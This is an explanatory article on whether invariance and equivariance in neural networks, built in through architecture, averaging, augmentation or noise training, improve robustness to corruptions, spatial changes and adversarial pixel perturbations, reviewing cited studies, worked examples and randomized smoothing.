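# Does Building Invariance into a Model Make It More Robust?

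## What invariance and robustness mean

A machine-learning model is invariant to a change in its input if its output stays the same. It is robust to the change if it keeps giving the right answer. A common heuristic is that invariance leads to robustness, so a model built to ignore noise, rotation, shifts or rewording will be harder to break. The reasoning is that some changes do not alter the right answer (a mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat), and if a model's output does not respond to such a change, the change cannot turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

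In *Invariant Backpropagation*, an early paper on this question, Demyanov, Bailey and colleagues (2015) wrote that an image usually keeps its label under small changes in position, size, angle or brightness, but that ordinary training doesn't use this knowledge. They wanted the label to stay the same under every change too small for a person to notice, which is a much stronger requirement.

Much of the heuristic's appeal comes from human vision. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks*, observe that neural networks make mistakes on both simple shifts and adversarial examples (inputs deliberately altered to make a model err), while human vision copes with both. The comparison is suggestive, but people having both abilities doesn't show that one produces the other. Human invariance is also a matter of degree, which is why Moerel,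 Grootswagers and colleagues (2026), in *Rotation-tolerant representations elucidate the time-course of high-level object processing*, prefer the word "tolerant" to "invariant". They recorded brain activity from sixteen adults who viewed 60 objects in eight orientations. Information about an object that held across orientations appeared within 100 milliseconds but peaked at around 200, later than information tied to a single orientation.

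### Invariance, equivariance and orbits

Write f for the model, x for an input, and gx for the input after a transformation g. The model is invariant to a set of transformations if

f(gx) = f(x)

for every x and every g in the set. The standard example, which Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, also use, is a cat-or-dog classifier that should give the same answer for a photograph and its mirror image.

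Sometimes the output ought to change. If a program draws a box around the cat and someone rotates the photograph, the box should rotate too. Equivariance is the name for this matching behaviour:

f(gx) = g f(x)

The g on the right acts on the output, so it may take a different form from the g that acts on the image. Invariance is the special case in which the g on the right leaves the output unchanged.

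The orbit of an input is the set of all versions of it that the transformations can produce. For example, a photograph's orbit under quarter turns contains four images. *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) describes an invariant function as one that is constant on each orbit. Mathematicians usually require the transformations to form a group, as quarter turns do. This means that combining any two of them gives a transformation in the group, and each can be undone by a transformation in the group. When the transformations form a group, every image belongs to exactly one orbit.

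If every member of an orbit has the same label, an invariant model is either right about all of them or wrong about all of them. A handwritten 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, so a digit reader should not be invariant to half turns. (The rotated-digit dataset that Kvinge and colleagues use contains the digits 0 to 8 and no 9s.) A model can be too invariant and ignore changes that alter the right answer, which *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats as a second kind of adversarial vulnerability. Invariance also doesn't make a model accurate. A program that answers "cat" to every input is perfectly invariant but useless, and Kvinge and colleagues found that networks with random weights can score as more invariant than networks with learned or built-in invariance.

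### How to impose invariance

One way to build a symmetry into the architecture is to share weights. A convolutional network, long the standard design for images, slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the picture and records how strongly each patch matches it. Because the weights are the same at every position, shifting the picture shifts the map of matches by the same amount, a property called equivariance to shifts. Averaging over the map at the end discards the positions, which makes the output invariant to shifts. Real networks are only approximately invariant. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, cite earlier findings that padding at the image border and filters that skip positions both disrupt the invariance.

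Ordinary convolution has no comparable property for rotation. In *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, Cohen and Welling (2016) extended convolution by applying each filter in four orientations at every position, so that a quarter turn of the image only rearranges the responses. They argue against making every layer invariant, because a network that discards position early can no longer detect whether features are in the right arrangement. It could detect two eyes and a mouth, but not whether the mouth was below the eyes. Networks therefore usually have many equivariant layers, with an invariant one at the end.

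Averaging works with any network. The user runs the model on every version of the input and takes the mean. Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, write the averaged model as

f°(x) = the average of f(gx) over all g in the group

Suppose a network gives the following scores for "cat" to the four quarter turns of one photograph, and calls anything above 0.5 a cat.

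| Turn applied by the averaging step | Score, photograph supplied upright | Score, photograph supplied a quarter turn round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Quarter | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Half | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Three-quarter | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The same four scores appear in a different order, so their average cannot change. The original network misses the cat when it is upside down (0.3), while the averaged one finds it in all four positions, though with less confidence than the original had in the upright photograph. If the photograph is tilted by 45 degrees, the network has to score four new images, and their average may differ from 0.6. The guarantee therefore covers only the four turns. Averaging also requires four runs of the network for each answer. For a continuous family such as all rotations, the user has to average over a random sample, which makes the invariance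 approximate.

Data augmentation is easier to set up and far more common. The developer adds transformed copies of the training examples, leaves their labels alone, and trains as usual. This does not restrict the architecture, but as *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (2024) notes, the network only learns the symmetry, so one can expect it to hold only approximately, and only towards the end of training and on inputs like the training data. Lyle and colleagues point out that augmentation minimises the average error over each orbit, and a function can have a low average error without being constant on the orbit.

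The remaining option is to penalise disagreement directly. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, add a term to the training loss (the number that training tries to make small):

loss = ordinary loss + λ × ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²

Here x′ is a transformed copy of x, chosen either at random or because it does the most damage, and λ sets how heavily disagreement is penalised. In the cat example, the gap between 0.9 upright and 0.3 upside down would add 0.36λ. Demyanov and colleagues used a related penalty that does not specify a transformation. They penalised the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which measures how fast the loss changes as the input changes. This pushed the network towards ignoring small changes in every direction.

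### Kinds of robustness

"Robust" has several meanings, and a good deal of confusion about the heuristic comes from sliding between them.

Corruption robustness is accuracy on randomly damaged inputs. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard test for it, which applies fifteen kinds of damage, including noise, blur, snow and fog, at five strengths each to photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The score is an average over these corruptions, which don't depend on the model being tested. The paper also measures how often a model f gives the same answer for an image x before and after a slight perturbation ε, written P(f(ε(x)) = f(x)). This probability measures invariance. It doesn't depend on the true label, so a model can score well while being consistently wrong.

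Spatial robustness is robustness to shifting, rotating or rescaling an image. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image. They tried 775 combinations on each image and counted the model as correct only if it classified every version correctly. A standard network's accuracy fell from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. Random rotations and shifts did much less harm than the worst-case ones, though they still lowered accuracy by up to 30%.

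Adversarial robustness also concerns the worst case, but the attacker may change each pixel separately, within a limit on the total size of the change. The score is the share of inputs that the model gets right under every permitted change.

A model can also be robust to a shift in the data, where the new photographs come from elsewhere and are unedited. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) reserves the term "natural" for test sets of unmodified images, such as a fresh collection assembled by following ImageNet's original procedure. The heuristic is hard to apply to these shifts because there is no transformation g to write down, and therefore no orbit on which to make a model constant. Robustness is also hard to measure here. In the paper's example, one model drops from 80% to 75% on the new data and another drops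 from 90% to 76%, so the second is still more accurate but has lost far more. To account for this, the paper uses "effective robustness", which is a model's accuracy on the new data minus the accuracy that its score on the old data would predict.

### Small perturbations and how to attack with them

Researchers limit the size of an alteration using a norm, a measure of length. An image is a long list of numbers, and a perturbation δ is a list of amounts to add to them. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest single amount, and the ℓ2 norm is its straight-line length. A typical ℓ∞ limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets each colour value change by up to 8 steps on the usual 255-step scale. People barely notice such a change.

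But a change that looks trivial can still be enormous by these measures, as Engstrom and colleagues stress. If the only white dot in a black image moves one pixel to the left, two pixels change by the full range, nearly 32 times the 8/255 limit. Shifts and small pixel perturbations are therefore different sets of changes, and a guarantee about one does not automatically apply to the other.

The size of the perturbation an attacker needs depends on the margin, the gap between the classes at the decision boundary. Singla and colleagues give a very simple example. Each class contains one image with a grey background (all zeros). One image has a single pixel set to +1, and the other has the same pixel set to −1. The two images are a distance of 2 apart. A linear classifier with its boundary halfway between them has a margin of 2, so an attacker must move either image by 1, half the margin, to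 reach the boundary. When Singla and colleagues trained an ordinary fully connected network on this task and attacked it, they needed a perturbation close to 1.

Adversarial training is the main defence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, formulate it as a contest:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

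The inner part of the formula is the attack, which searches the permitted set S for the perturbation that makes the loss L largest on an input x with label y. The outer part is training, which adjusts the weights θ to make that largest loss small. *Are All Features Created Equal?*, a set of lecture slides by Mądry, labels the same formula "Desired invariance". The label fits because adversarial training trains the model to be invariant within a small ball around each input, and also requires its constant answer there to be correct.

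Unlike orbits, balls around neighbouring images overlap. A model that held its answer fixed within a ball around every possible image would therefore have to give the same answer along any chain of overlapping balls. Some such chain joins every cat to every dog, so the model would have to give the same answer for every image. Because orbits don't overlap, a model can be constant on each of them and still tell cats from dogs. Yang and colleagues prove a version of this, showing that, given unlimited data, a model that minimises the worst-case loss also minimises the ordinary loss when all the transformed versions of an image share a label. They note that this condition does not hold in general for ℓ∞ balls.

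Three attacks recur throughout this literature:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel once, by the full permitted amount, in whichever direction raises the loss.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps of the same sort and returns to the permitted ball whenever a step leaves it.
- AutoAttack runs four different attacks without any hand-tuning: two self-adjusting versions of PGD and two methods of other kinds.

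The choice of attack matters a great deal when weighing evidence, because a weak attack makes a model look robust. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and ran it on more than 50 published models. In all but two cases, accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than ten percentage points.

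### The question in dispute

If a model is exactly invariant to quarter turns, and quarter turns preserve the label, then a quarter turn cannot make a correct prediction wrong. Nobody disputes this narrow form of the heuristic, but people usually also hope that a model with the right symmetries, or one trained with random noise, will withstand changes that its design and training did not include. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) asks whether symmetry built into the architecture can improve adversarial robustness without any adversarial training.

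Yao and colleagues' experiment shows why it isn't obvious whether invariance to one change makes a model robust to others. Their network averaged its output over eight crops of each CIFAR-10 image. With ordinary training, it kept 13% accuracy under a PGD attack, compared with 4% for a network without the averaging, but both scored zero under a closely related attack. When they added adversarial training, using attacks that had to work on all the crops at once, accuracy under PGD rose to 54.4%, compared with 49.7% for adversarial training alone. These tests predate AutoAttack and used only seven PGD steps, so they may overstate the gains. Even taken at face value, the results show that averaging over crops helped very little by itself and only modestly when combined with a defence aimed at the attack.

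## The view that built-in symmetry makes a model robust

Yao and colleagues tested an ordinary network that averaged its outputs at the end. People who hold this view want the symmetry built into the layers, so that training can only produce functions that have it.

Wang, Uddin and colleagues argue in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* that symmetry limits the functions a network can represent, which leaves it fewer ways to fit its training data by accident. They attribute adversarial weakness partly to too little training data, which leaves a network relying on background textures and chance correlations between nearby pixels. A symmetry rules out many of these accidental fits and lets each training image stand in for its whole orbit, the set of its transformed versions. Wang and colleagues also expect symmetry to smooth the network's gradients, so that its output changes more slowly as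 the pixels change and an attacker needs a larger perturbation. Robustness would then come from the architecture, without adversarial training, which takes a lot of computation and often lowers accuracy on clean images. Jegelka and Tahmasebi (2025), in *Recent developments in geometric machine learning*, also list robustness among the things that symmetry affects, alongside generalisation and the number of examples a model needs.

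### How a group convolution shares weights

The usual way to build in rotational symmetry is Cohen and Welling's group convolution. For example, a two-by-two filter with 1s in its top row and −1s in its bottom row responds to a bright area above a dark one. Its response to a patch is the sum of each weight times the pixel beneath it. A group convolution computes this response for four copies of the filter, each rotated a quarter turn from the last.

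On a patch whose top two pixels are 1 and whose bottom two are 0, the four copies give 2, 0, −2 and 0. If the patch makes a quarter turn clockwise, they give 0, 2, 0 and −2. These are the same numbers, each moved one place along. Training adjusts only four weights, because the other copies are always rotations of the first. In symbols, the response for a shift and rotation g is

[f ⋆ ψ](g) = the sum over pixels y of f(y) ψ(g⁻¹y)

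where f is the image, ψ is the filter, and g⁻¹y is the point of the original filter that lands on pixel y once g has moved and turned it.

The output is a stack of four maps, one for each orientation, so the filters in the next layer need four planes of weights. To rotate one of these filters, the program turns each plane by 90 degrees and moves it one place along the stack. The layer can therefore detect that two features have a certain orientation relative to each other, whichever way up the whole object is. Every later layer works the same way. After the last one, the network takes the maximum over the four orientations. In the example, this maximum is 2 both before and after the turn.

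Cohen and Welling tried this on randomly rotated handwritten digits, and the error rate fell from 5.0% for an ordinary network to 2.3% for one with about the same number of weights. A version that took the maximum over orientations after every layer reached only 3.2%, which supports their warning against making layers invariant too early. On CIFAR-10, without data augmentation, building in quarter turns and mirror images cut the error rate of a 44-layer network from 9.5% to 6.5%, even though most of the photographs show objects the right way up. So the claim that symmetry helps a network learn from limited data looks sound.

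Galaxy images are a cleaner test because they have no right way up. *E(2) Equivariant Neural Networks for Robust Galaxy Morphology Classification* (2023) reports that equivariant networks classified galaxies more accurately than ordinary ones. The best reached 95.5% accuracy and lost less than 6% on images with 50% noise. All the equivariant networks were also less sensitive to single-pixel changes than a matching ordinary network. This is encouraging, but it is much harder to resist an attacker who can change every pixel.

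### What the theory proves

The best proof in favour of the view concerns linear networks, which have no non-linear steps between their layers and so separate two classes with a flat boundary. In *On the Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Steerable Networks*, Chen and Zhu (2023) proved that training moves any network in a broad equivariant family, which includes group convolutions, towards the invariant boundary with the widest margin. If the transformations preserve lengths, as quarter turns do, this boundary's margin on the training images and all their transformed copies is at least as wide as that of an ordinary linear network trained on the same images. The proof assumes that an invariant boundary can separate the classes, and the network may approach the widest-margin boundary extremely slowly.

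An example with two-pixel images illustrates the theorem. Suppose one class contains the image (2, 0), the other contains (−2, 0), and mirroring swaps the two pixels. An ordinary network learns to use only the left pixel, but an invariant network has to treat both pixels the same way, so it uses their sum.

| Network | Change needed to reach the boundary, original images | Change needed, originals and mirror images |
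|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 0 |
| Invariant | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The invariant network is much safer if the test includes the mirror images, which lie exactly on the ordinary network's boundary, but the ordinary network is harder to attack if the test contains only the originals. In Chen and Zhu's setting, the ordinary network always does at least as well on the original images because it converges to the linear boundary with the widest margin. Experiments with non-linear networks have found a similar trade-off. Chen and Zhu also proved that an ordinary linear network trained on the augmented data ends up with the same boundary as the equivariant one, so at least in this setting, the extra margin doesn't depend on building the symmetry in.

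For non-linear networks, Wang and colleagues offer an argument about gradients. It starts from a standard bound on how far an attacker must move an image x:

distance ≥ m(x) / L

Here m(x) is the predicted class's lead over its nearest rival, and L is the steepest gradient of that lead anywhere nearby. (Wang and colleagues use a method called CLEVER, which only estimates L, so the resulting figure is not a guarantee.) Their first theorem is that the gradient has the same length all along an orbit:

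‖∇m(gx)‖ = ‖∇m(x)‖

This is true for quarter turns. The scores around a rotated image are a rotated copy of the scores around the original, so the gradients at the two images have the same length. But both gradients can be very long. For example, a classifier might output "cat" whenever sin(1000b) is positive, where b is the image's average brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. Turning the image doesn't change b, so the classifier is exactly invariant and satisfies the theorem. Yet an attacker can change its output on almost any image by shifting every pixel's brightness by about 0.003.

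The proof also contains a step that doesn't follow. Wang and colleagues show that the gradient has the same length everywhere on the orbit, then set L equal to its length at x. But L has to hold across a whole ball around the orbit, and nearly all the points in that ball belong to other orbits, where the gradient may be much longer.

Wang and colleagues' second theorem is that the gradient changes much more when an image moves off its orbit than along it. They present this as a way of suppressing adversarial sensitivity, which seems backwards, because an attacker can leave the orbit, and they acknowledge in their proof that symmetry does not constrain the gradient there. The lack of constraint also doesn't prove that the gradient must change a lot. For quarter turns, the orbit consists of four separate images, so there is no direction along it and every small perturbation leaves it. Even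 for continuous rotations and shifts, the orbit of a CIFAR-10 image has at most three dimensions in a 3,072-dimensional space.

Part of the smoothing argument is correct. If a user averages a network's output over an orbit of quarter turns, the gradient of the average cannot be longer than the average length of the individual gradients, and it will be shorter if they partly cancel. But averaging can also shrink the lead m(x), as in the cat example, where a score of 0.9 became 0.6. Robustness depends on the ratio of the lead to the gradient's length, and no theorem here shows that averaging improves that ratio.

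### Pixel attacks without adversarial training

Support for the claim must therefore come from the experiments. Wang and colleagues compared an ordinary convolutional network with several equivariant designs, all trained without adversarial examples. In the parallel designs, an ordinary branch and a rotation-equivariant branch both process the image, and later layers receive both sets of results. One version adds a scale-equivariant branch. A weighted design has the same three branches but sums their results using learned weights. In the cascaded design, the different kinds of layer are arranged in sequence. They also built networks in which every convolution is rotation-equivariant.

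*Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* gives these results for ten-layer networks. CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs like CIFAR-10, but with a hundred classes.

| Dataset and network | Largest change per pixel | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.01 | 33.2% | 11.0% |
| CIFAR-10, parallel with rotation and scale | 0.01 | 75.1% | 64.8% |
| CIFAR-10, fully equivariant | 0.01 | 73.0% | 65.0% |
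| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.05 | 18.6% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, fully equivariant | 0.05 | 60.2% | 37.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 0.01 | 13.6% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-100, parallel with rotation and scale | 0.01 | 40.0% | 29.6% |

A limit of 0.01 is only about a third of the usual 8/255. But at 0.03, close to the usual limit, the fully equivariant network still had 52.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 54.0% for an ordinary network with adversarial training. If these numbers are right, symmetry provides nearly all the benefit of adversarial training without requiring that training.

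Wang and colleagues ran only FGSM and PGD. They did not run AutoAttack, which Melis, Scionis and colleagues describe in *Less is More?* as a widely recognised standard. They also did not run an attack adapted to their designs, which might find weaknesses that AutoAttack misses. Accuracy often fell when Croce and Hein retested published defences, so it's safest to treat these figures as upper limits.

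The differences between the designs are also hard to explain by symmetry. The weighted network has the same three branches as the best parallel network, yet its accuracy under PGD was close to zero at the larger perturbations, and so was the cascaded network's. How a network combines its branches seems to matter at least as much as the symmetry inside them.

The results on CIFAR-10C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption to CIFAR-10 images, are stranger still. Wang and colleagues appear to have attacked the corrupted images, since the scores fall towards zero as the permitted perturbation grows. These are the average accuracies:

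| Network | Perturbation of 0.01 | Perturbation of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.28% | 1.34% |
| Parallel, rotation only | 13.59% | 3.28% |
| Parallel, rotation and scale | 2.95% | 0.05% |
| Weighted | 3.01% | 0.07% |
| Cascaded | 2.76% | 0.10% |

Three of the four equivariant designs did worse than the ordinary network. The parallel design with rotation and scale kept 64.8% under PGD on clean images but only 8.4% on images with altered brightness. The two tests may have used networks of different depths, which would explain some of the gap. Even so, such a large drop after a fairly mild corruption suggests that PGD may have failed on the clean images for some reason other than robustness.

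By contrast, the earlier *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo, 2018) found no significant gain in robustness over ordinary networks. It tested three kinds of rotation-equivariant network, including Cohen and Welling's, against FGSM and another pixel attack, DeepFool. The attacks completely fooled the networks in almost all cases. The two sets of experiments used different networks, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But without a proof that symmetry should help, or a test of the networks that seem to benefit against a strong attack, the claim that symmetry by itself protects against pixel attacks looks doubtful.

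### Rotations and shifts

The evidence for this view is much stronger for the kinds of change that the symmetry describes. Dumont and colleagues also attacked CIFAR-10 images with rotations of up to 10 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels. These attacks succeeded 88% of the time against an ordinary network and 70% of the time against an equivariant one. The equivariant network was still easy to fool, which is unsurprising because its guarantee covers quarter turns, not the small rotations used in the attacks.

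Yang and colleagues asked whether a penalty during training could match a specialised architecture. They scored networks with Engstrom and colleagues' worst-case test of 775 small rotations and shifts. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, with a dash for each combination they did not test. The equivariant network is Cohen and Welling's 44-layer design.

| Training | Ordinary network | Equivariant network |
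|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.5% | 16.9% |
| Random rotations added | 58.3% | 71.6% |
| Random rotations and shifts, with penalty | 73.5% | – |
| Adversarial rotations and shifts | 71.2% | – |
| Adversarial rotations and shifts, with penalty | 77.5% | – |

Adding the penalty to adversarial training removed 22% of the remaining errors, and the reduction was similar on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Yang and colleagues concluded that regularised training matches or beats networks designed by hand for the symmetry. The best scores support this, but the comparison favours the ordinary network because only it received the penalty. When both networks trained with random rotations and no penalty, the equivariant one scored 13 points higher, although it was also deeper (44 layers against 32).

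A later test reversed the ranking. In *Training or Architecture?* (2021), Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues built a network that turns every image to a standard orientation, in which brightness increases upwards on average, before classifying it. All rotations of a photograph therefore lead to the same picture, apart from small errors in redrawing the pixels. The researchers tested the full circle of rotations in one-degree steps. On CIFAR-10, their network, trained with random rotations, classified 71.1% of images correctly at every angle, compared with 52.3% for the best version of adversarial training with a penalty. It was also more accurate on upright images, at 85.4% against 71.3%.

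Yang and colleagues' conclusion therefore seems to hold for small rotations and the architectures they tried. When rotations cover the full circle, a network has to learn far more from samples, while the standardising step handles every angle at once. The invariance still lowers accuracy on upright CIFAR-10 images, where a standard network scores 94.0%, presumably because the standard network can use their orientation. On photographs of skin lesions, which have no natural top, Gandikota and colleagues' network lost very little accuracy on unrotated images (93.4% against 93.8%), and its worst-case accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.6%. Building in symmetry is most attractive for tasks like this one, where the symmetry really holds. Tasks involving molecules and point clouds are other examples, and *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann,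 2023) studies what robustness can be proved for them.

Yao and colleagues also combined symmetry with adversarial training by training a network against attacks that had to work on every crop of an image at once. On handwritten digits, training against a separate attack on each crop and then averaging over crops gave 93.4% accuracy under PGD, barely more than the 93.2% from ordinary adversarial training. Training against joint attacks gave 95.7%. On CIFAR-10, the jointly trained network scored between 52.6% and 54.1% on single crops and 54.4% with averaging. Most of the gain therefore came from the harder attacks during training, and little from the averaging that made the output more invariant.

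The method also needed less data, at least on digits. With only 300 training images, its accuracy under attack was 68.2%, compared with 35.0% for ordinary adversarial training. The same comparison on CIFAR-10 gave 12.7% and 10%, both close to chance.

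## The view that tolerance of random noise makes a model robust

A designer can specify in advance how a rotation or a shift will change an image, but random noise can change it in any direction. Exact invariance to noise would force a network to give every image the same answer, so developers aim for tolerance. They add random noise to the training data and hope that a network that copes with thousands of random perturbations will also cope with one chosen by an attacker. This hope has a sound mathematical basis, and one version of the idea has been proved.

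### Noise as a penalty on the gradient

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what small amounts of noise do to training. Take a network with output y(x), a target t, and the squared-error loss ½(y(x) − t)². During training, a random vector ξ is added to the input. Its entries average zero, have variance η² and are uncorrelated with each other. If ξ is small, the output is approximately

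y(x + ξ) ≈ y(x) + ξ·∇y + ½ Σ ξᵢξⱼ ∂²y/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ

The next step is to put this into the loss and average over the noise. Terms containing a single ξᵢ average to zero, and so do products of two different entries. The squares average to η², which leaves

average noisy loss ≈ ½(y − t)² + ½η²‖∇y‖² + ½η²(y − t)∇²y

The second term penalizes the squared length of the gradient, so the network does better if its output changes slowly with the input. For example, if the output has a slope of 3 at some input, noise of 0.1 adds ½ × 0.01 × 9 = 0.045 to the loss. Halving the slope would cut this to about 0.011.

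The third term, which involves the curvature of the output, ∇²y, drops out when the noise is small and the output is close to the one with the lowest squared error. Otherwise it could be negative, which would make it a strange thing to minimise. (Bishop prints it with half this coefficient, but the error doesn't matter because the term drops out.) Suppose the data contain 100 near-identical blurry photographs, of which 70 are labelled "cat" (t = 1) and 30 are not (t = 0). The output with the lowest squared error is the average label, 0.7. At that output, y − t is −0.3 for the 70 cats and +0.7 for the other 30, so the errors add up to zero. All 100 images share the same curvature, so the third term cancels too. The noise shifts the best output by an amount proportional to η², which leaves only a remainder of order η⁴.

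So for small noise, training on noisy inputs amounts to training on clean inputs with a gradient penalty, the "Tikhonov regularization" of the title. The argument assumes plenty of data and a network flexible enough to predict the average label. The penalty resembles the one that Demyanov and colleagues impose directly, without adding noise.

Bishop was interested in accuracy on new data, not in attackers. But his result is the best theoretical argument for this view, because a smaller gradient also limits what an attacker can do.

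### Average and worst-case changes

Random noise barely changes a model's output even when the gradient is large enough for an attacker to exploit. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose the network's output has a slope of +0.02 or −0.02 with respect to each of them. Random noise of 0.01 per number raises the output through some numbers and lowers it through others. These effects mostly cancel, so the output typically changes by only 0.011. An attacker who also moves each number by 0.01, but always in the harmful direction, changes the output by 0.61.

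The attacker does 55 times as much damage with a perturbation of about the same length. In this example the ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels it would be 388. Squared-error loss widens the gap. If the output starts out exactly right, the noise adds about 0.00006 to the loss and the attack adds 0.19, so training on noise penalises the weakness very little. Demyanov and colleagues' expansion of the loss under attack implies the same. The extra loss from an attack grows in proportion to the attack's size, while Bishop's noise penalty grows with the square of the noise's size, so the penalty is far smaller when the attack and the noise are both small.

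A network that behaves very well on average can therefore still behave very badly in the worst case. Larger noise strengthens the penalty, but Bishop's approximation no longer holds when the noise is large, and a different argument applies.

### What errors in noise imply

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from the mistakes that a network makes on noisy images and ask how close the nearest mistake must be to the clean image. For a flat decision boundary, the answer is exact. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across it, and this part is a single bell-curve variable with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. If a fraction μ of the noisy copies end up on the wrong side, the distance from the clean image to the boundary is

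d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. For noise of 0.1 per pixel value and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the boundary is 0.23 away. The noise itself is much longer than this, because its typical length is σ√n for an input of n numbers.

| Input | Numbers in the input | Typical length of the noise | Distance to the boundary |
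|---|---|---|---|
| Toy example | 3 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 5.5 | 0.23 |
| Colour image, 224 by 224 | 150,528 | 39 | 0.23 |

On the largest image, the network classifies 99% of random perturbations of length 39 correctly, but a perturbation of length 0.23 can fool it. If spread evenly over the whole image, the smaller perturbation would change each value by about 0.0006, or a sixth of one step on the usual 255-step scale. This can happen even when the decision boundary has no unusual shape.

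The formula also suggests that a lower error rate in noise should push the boundary farther away, as the noise view requires, but the distance grows slowly as the error rate falls. To move the boundary from 0.23 to 0.5 with the same noise, the error rate would have to fall from one in a hundred to about one in 3.5 million.

Real boundaries aren't flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and compared that level with the distance to the nearest error that a PGD attack could find. Most images fell close to the flat-boundary prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most from the prediction, with errors farther away than predicted.

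For individual images, though, the nearest error can be much closer than the formula predicts. In one of the paper's examples, an ImageNet network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle, from which the formula predicts a poodle boundary 0.246 away. An attack aimed at "miniature poodle" succeeded at 0.189, reasonably close to the prediction, but an attack that could aim for any wrong label succeeded at 0.024.

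The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a similar result without assuming a flat boundary. It implies that if a network errs on a fraction μ of noisy copies, with μ below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For a given μ, a flat boundary keeps errors farthest from the typical noisy copy. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews related results, which show that as inputs gain dimensions, a smaller and smaller average change per pixel can push most points out of any region that fills less than half the space. Ford and colleagues point out that such proofs usually concern simple artificial distributions, not photographs. Their own use of the inequality is more realistic, but it applies to errors near noisy images, not errors near the clean one.

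More importantly, the theorem can't be used to infer robustness from tolerance of noise. It gives a maximum distance to the nearest error, so it can show that a network with many errors in noise is vulnerable, but a network with few may still have one very close to the clean image. Suppose the error region is a flat sheet 0.0001 thick that passes 0.01 from the clean image. Noise of 0.1 lands in it only about 0.04% of the time. The flat-boundary formula would put the nearest error at 0.34, over thirty times its actual distance.

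Ford and colleagues found that training on noise improved adversarial robustness moderately, and that adversarial training improved it more. Low error on noisy images is hard to achieve. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on its noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. They also found an exception to the link between noise tolerance and adversarial robustness. An adversarially trained digit classifier resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary one but did no better in noise.

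The evidence seems to support a more modest use of noise, screening out bad defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that stronger attacks had already broken, and none of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Running this easy test would have given the defences' inventors good reason to doubt their results.

### Randomized smoothing

Noise tolerance does lead to a guarantee if the user changes how the network gives its answer. In randomized smoothing, the user never relies on the network's response to the image itself. The user runs the network on many noisy copies and takes a vote. Earlier researchers had proposed the method and proved weaker guarantees for it, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the strongest one possible. If f is the original network, the smoothed classifier g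 is

g(x) = the class that f is most likely to give for x + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise of size σ

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so their certification procedure estimates them:

1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies of the image, such as 100, and take the most common answer as a provisional class.
2. Run f on a much larger fresh batch, such as 100,000, and count the votes for that class.
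3. From the count, calculate a number p that the true vote share exceeds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

The radius is an ℓ2 distance, and the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning one within which g's answer could change.

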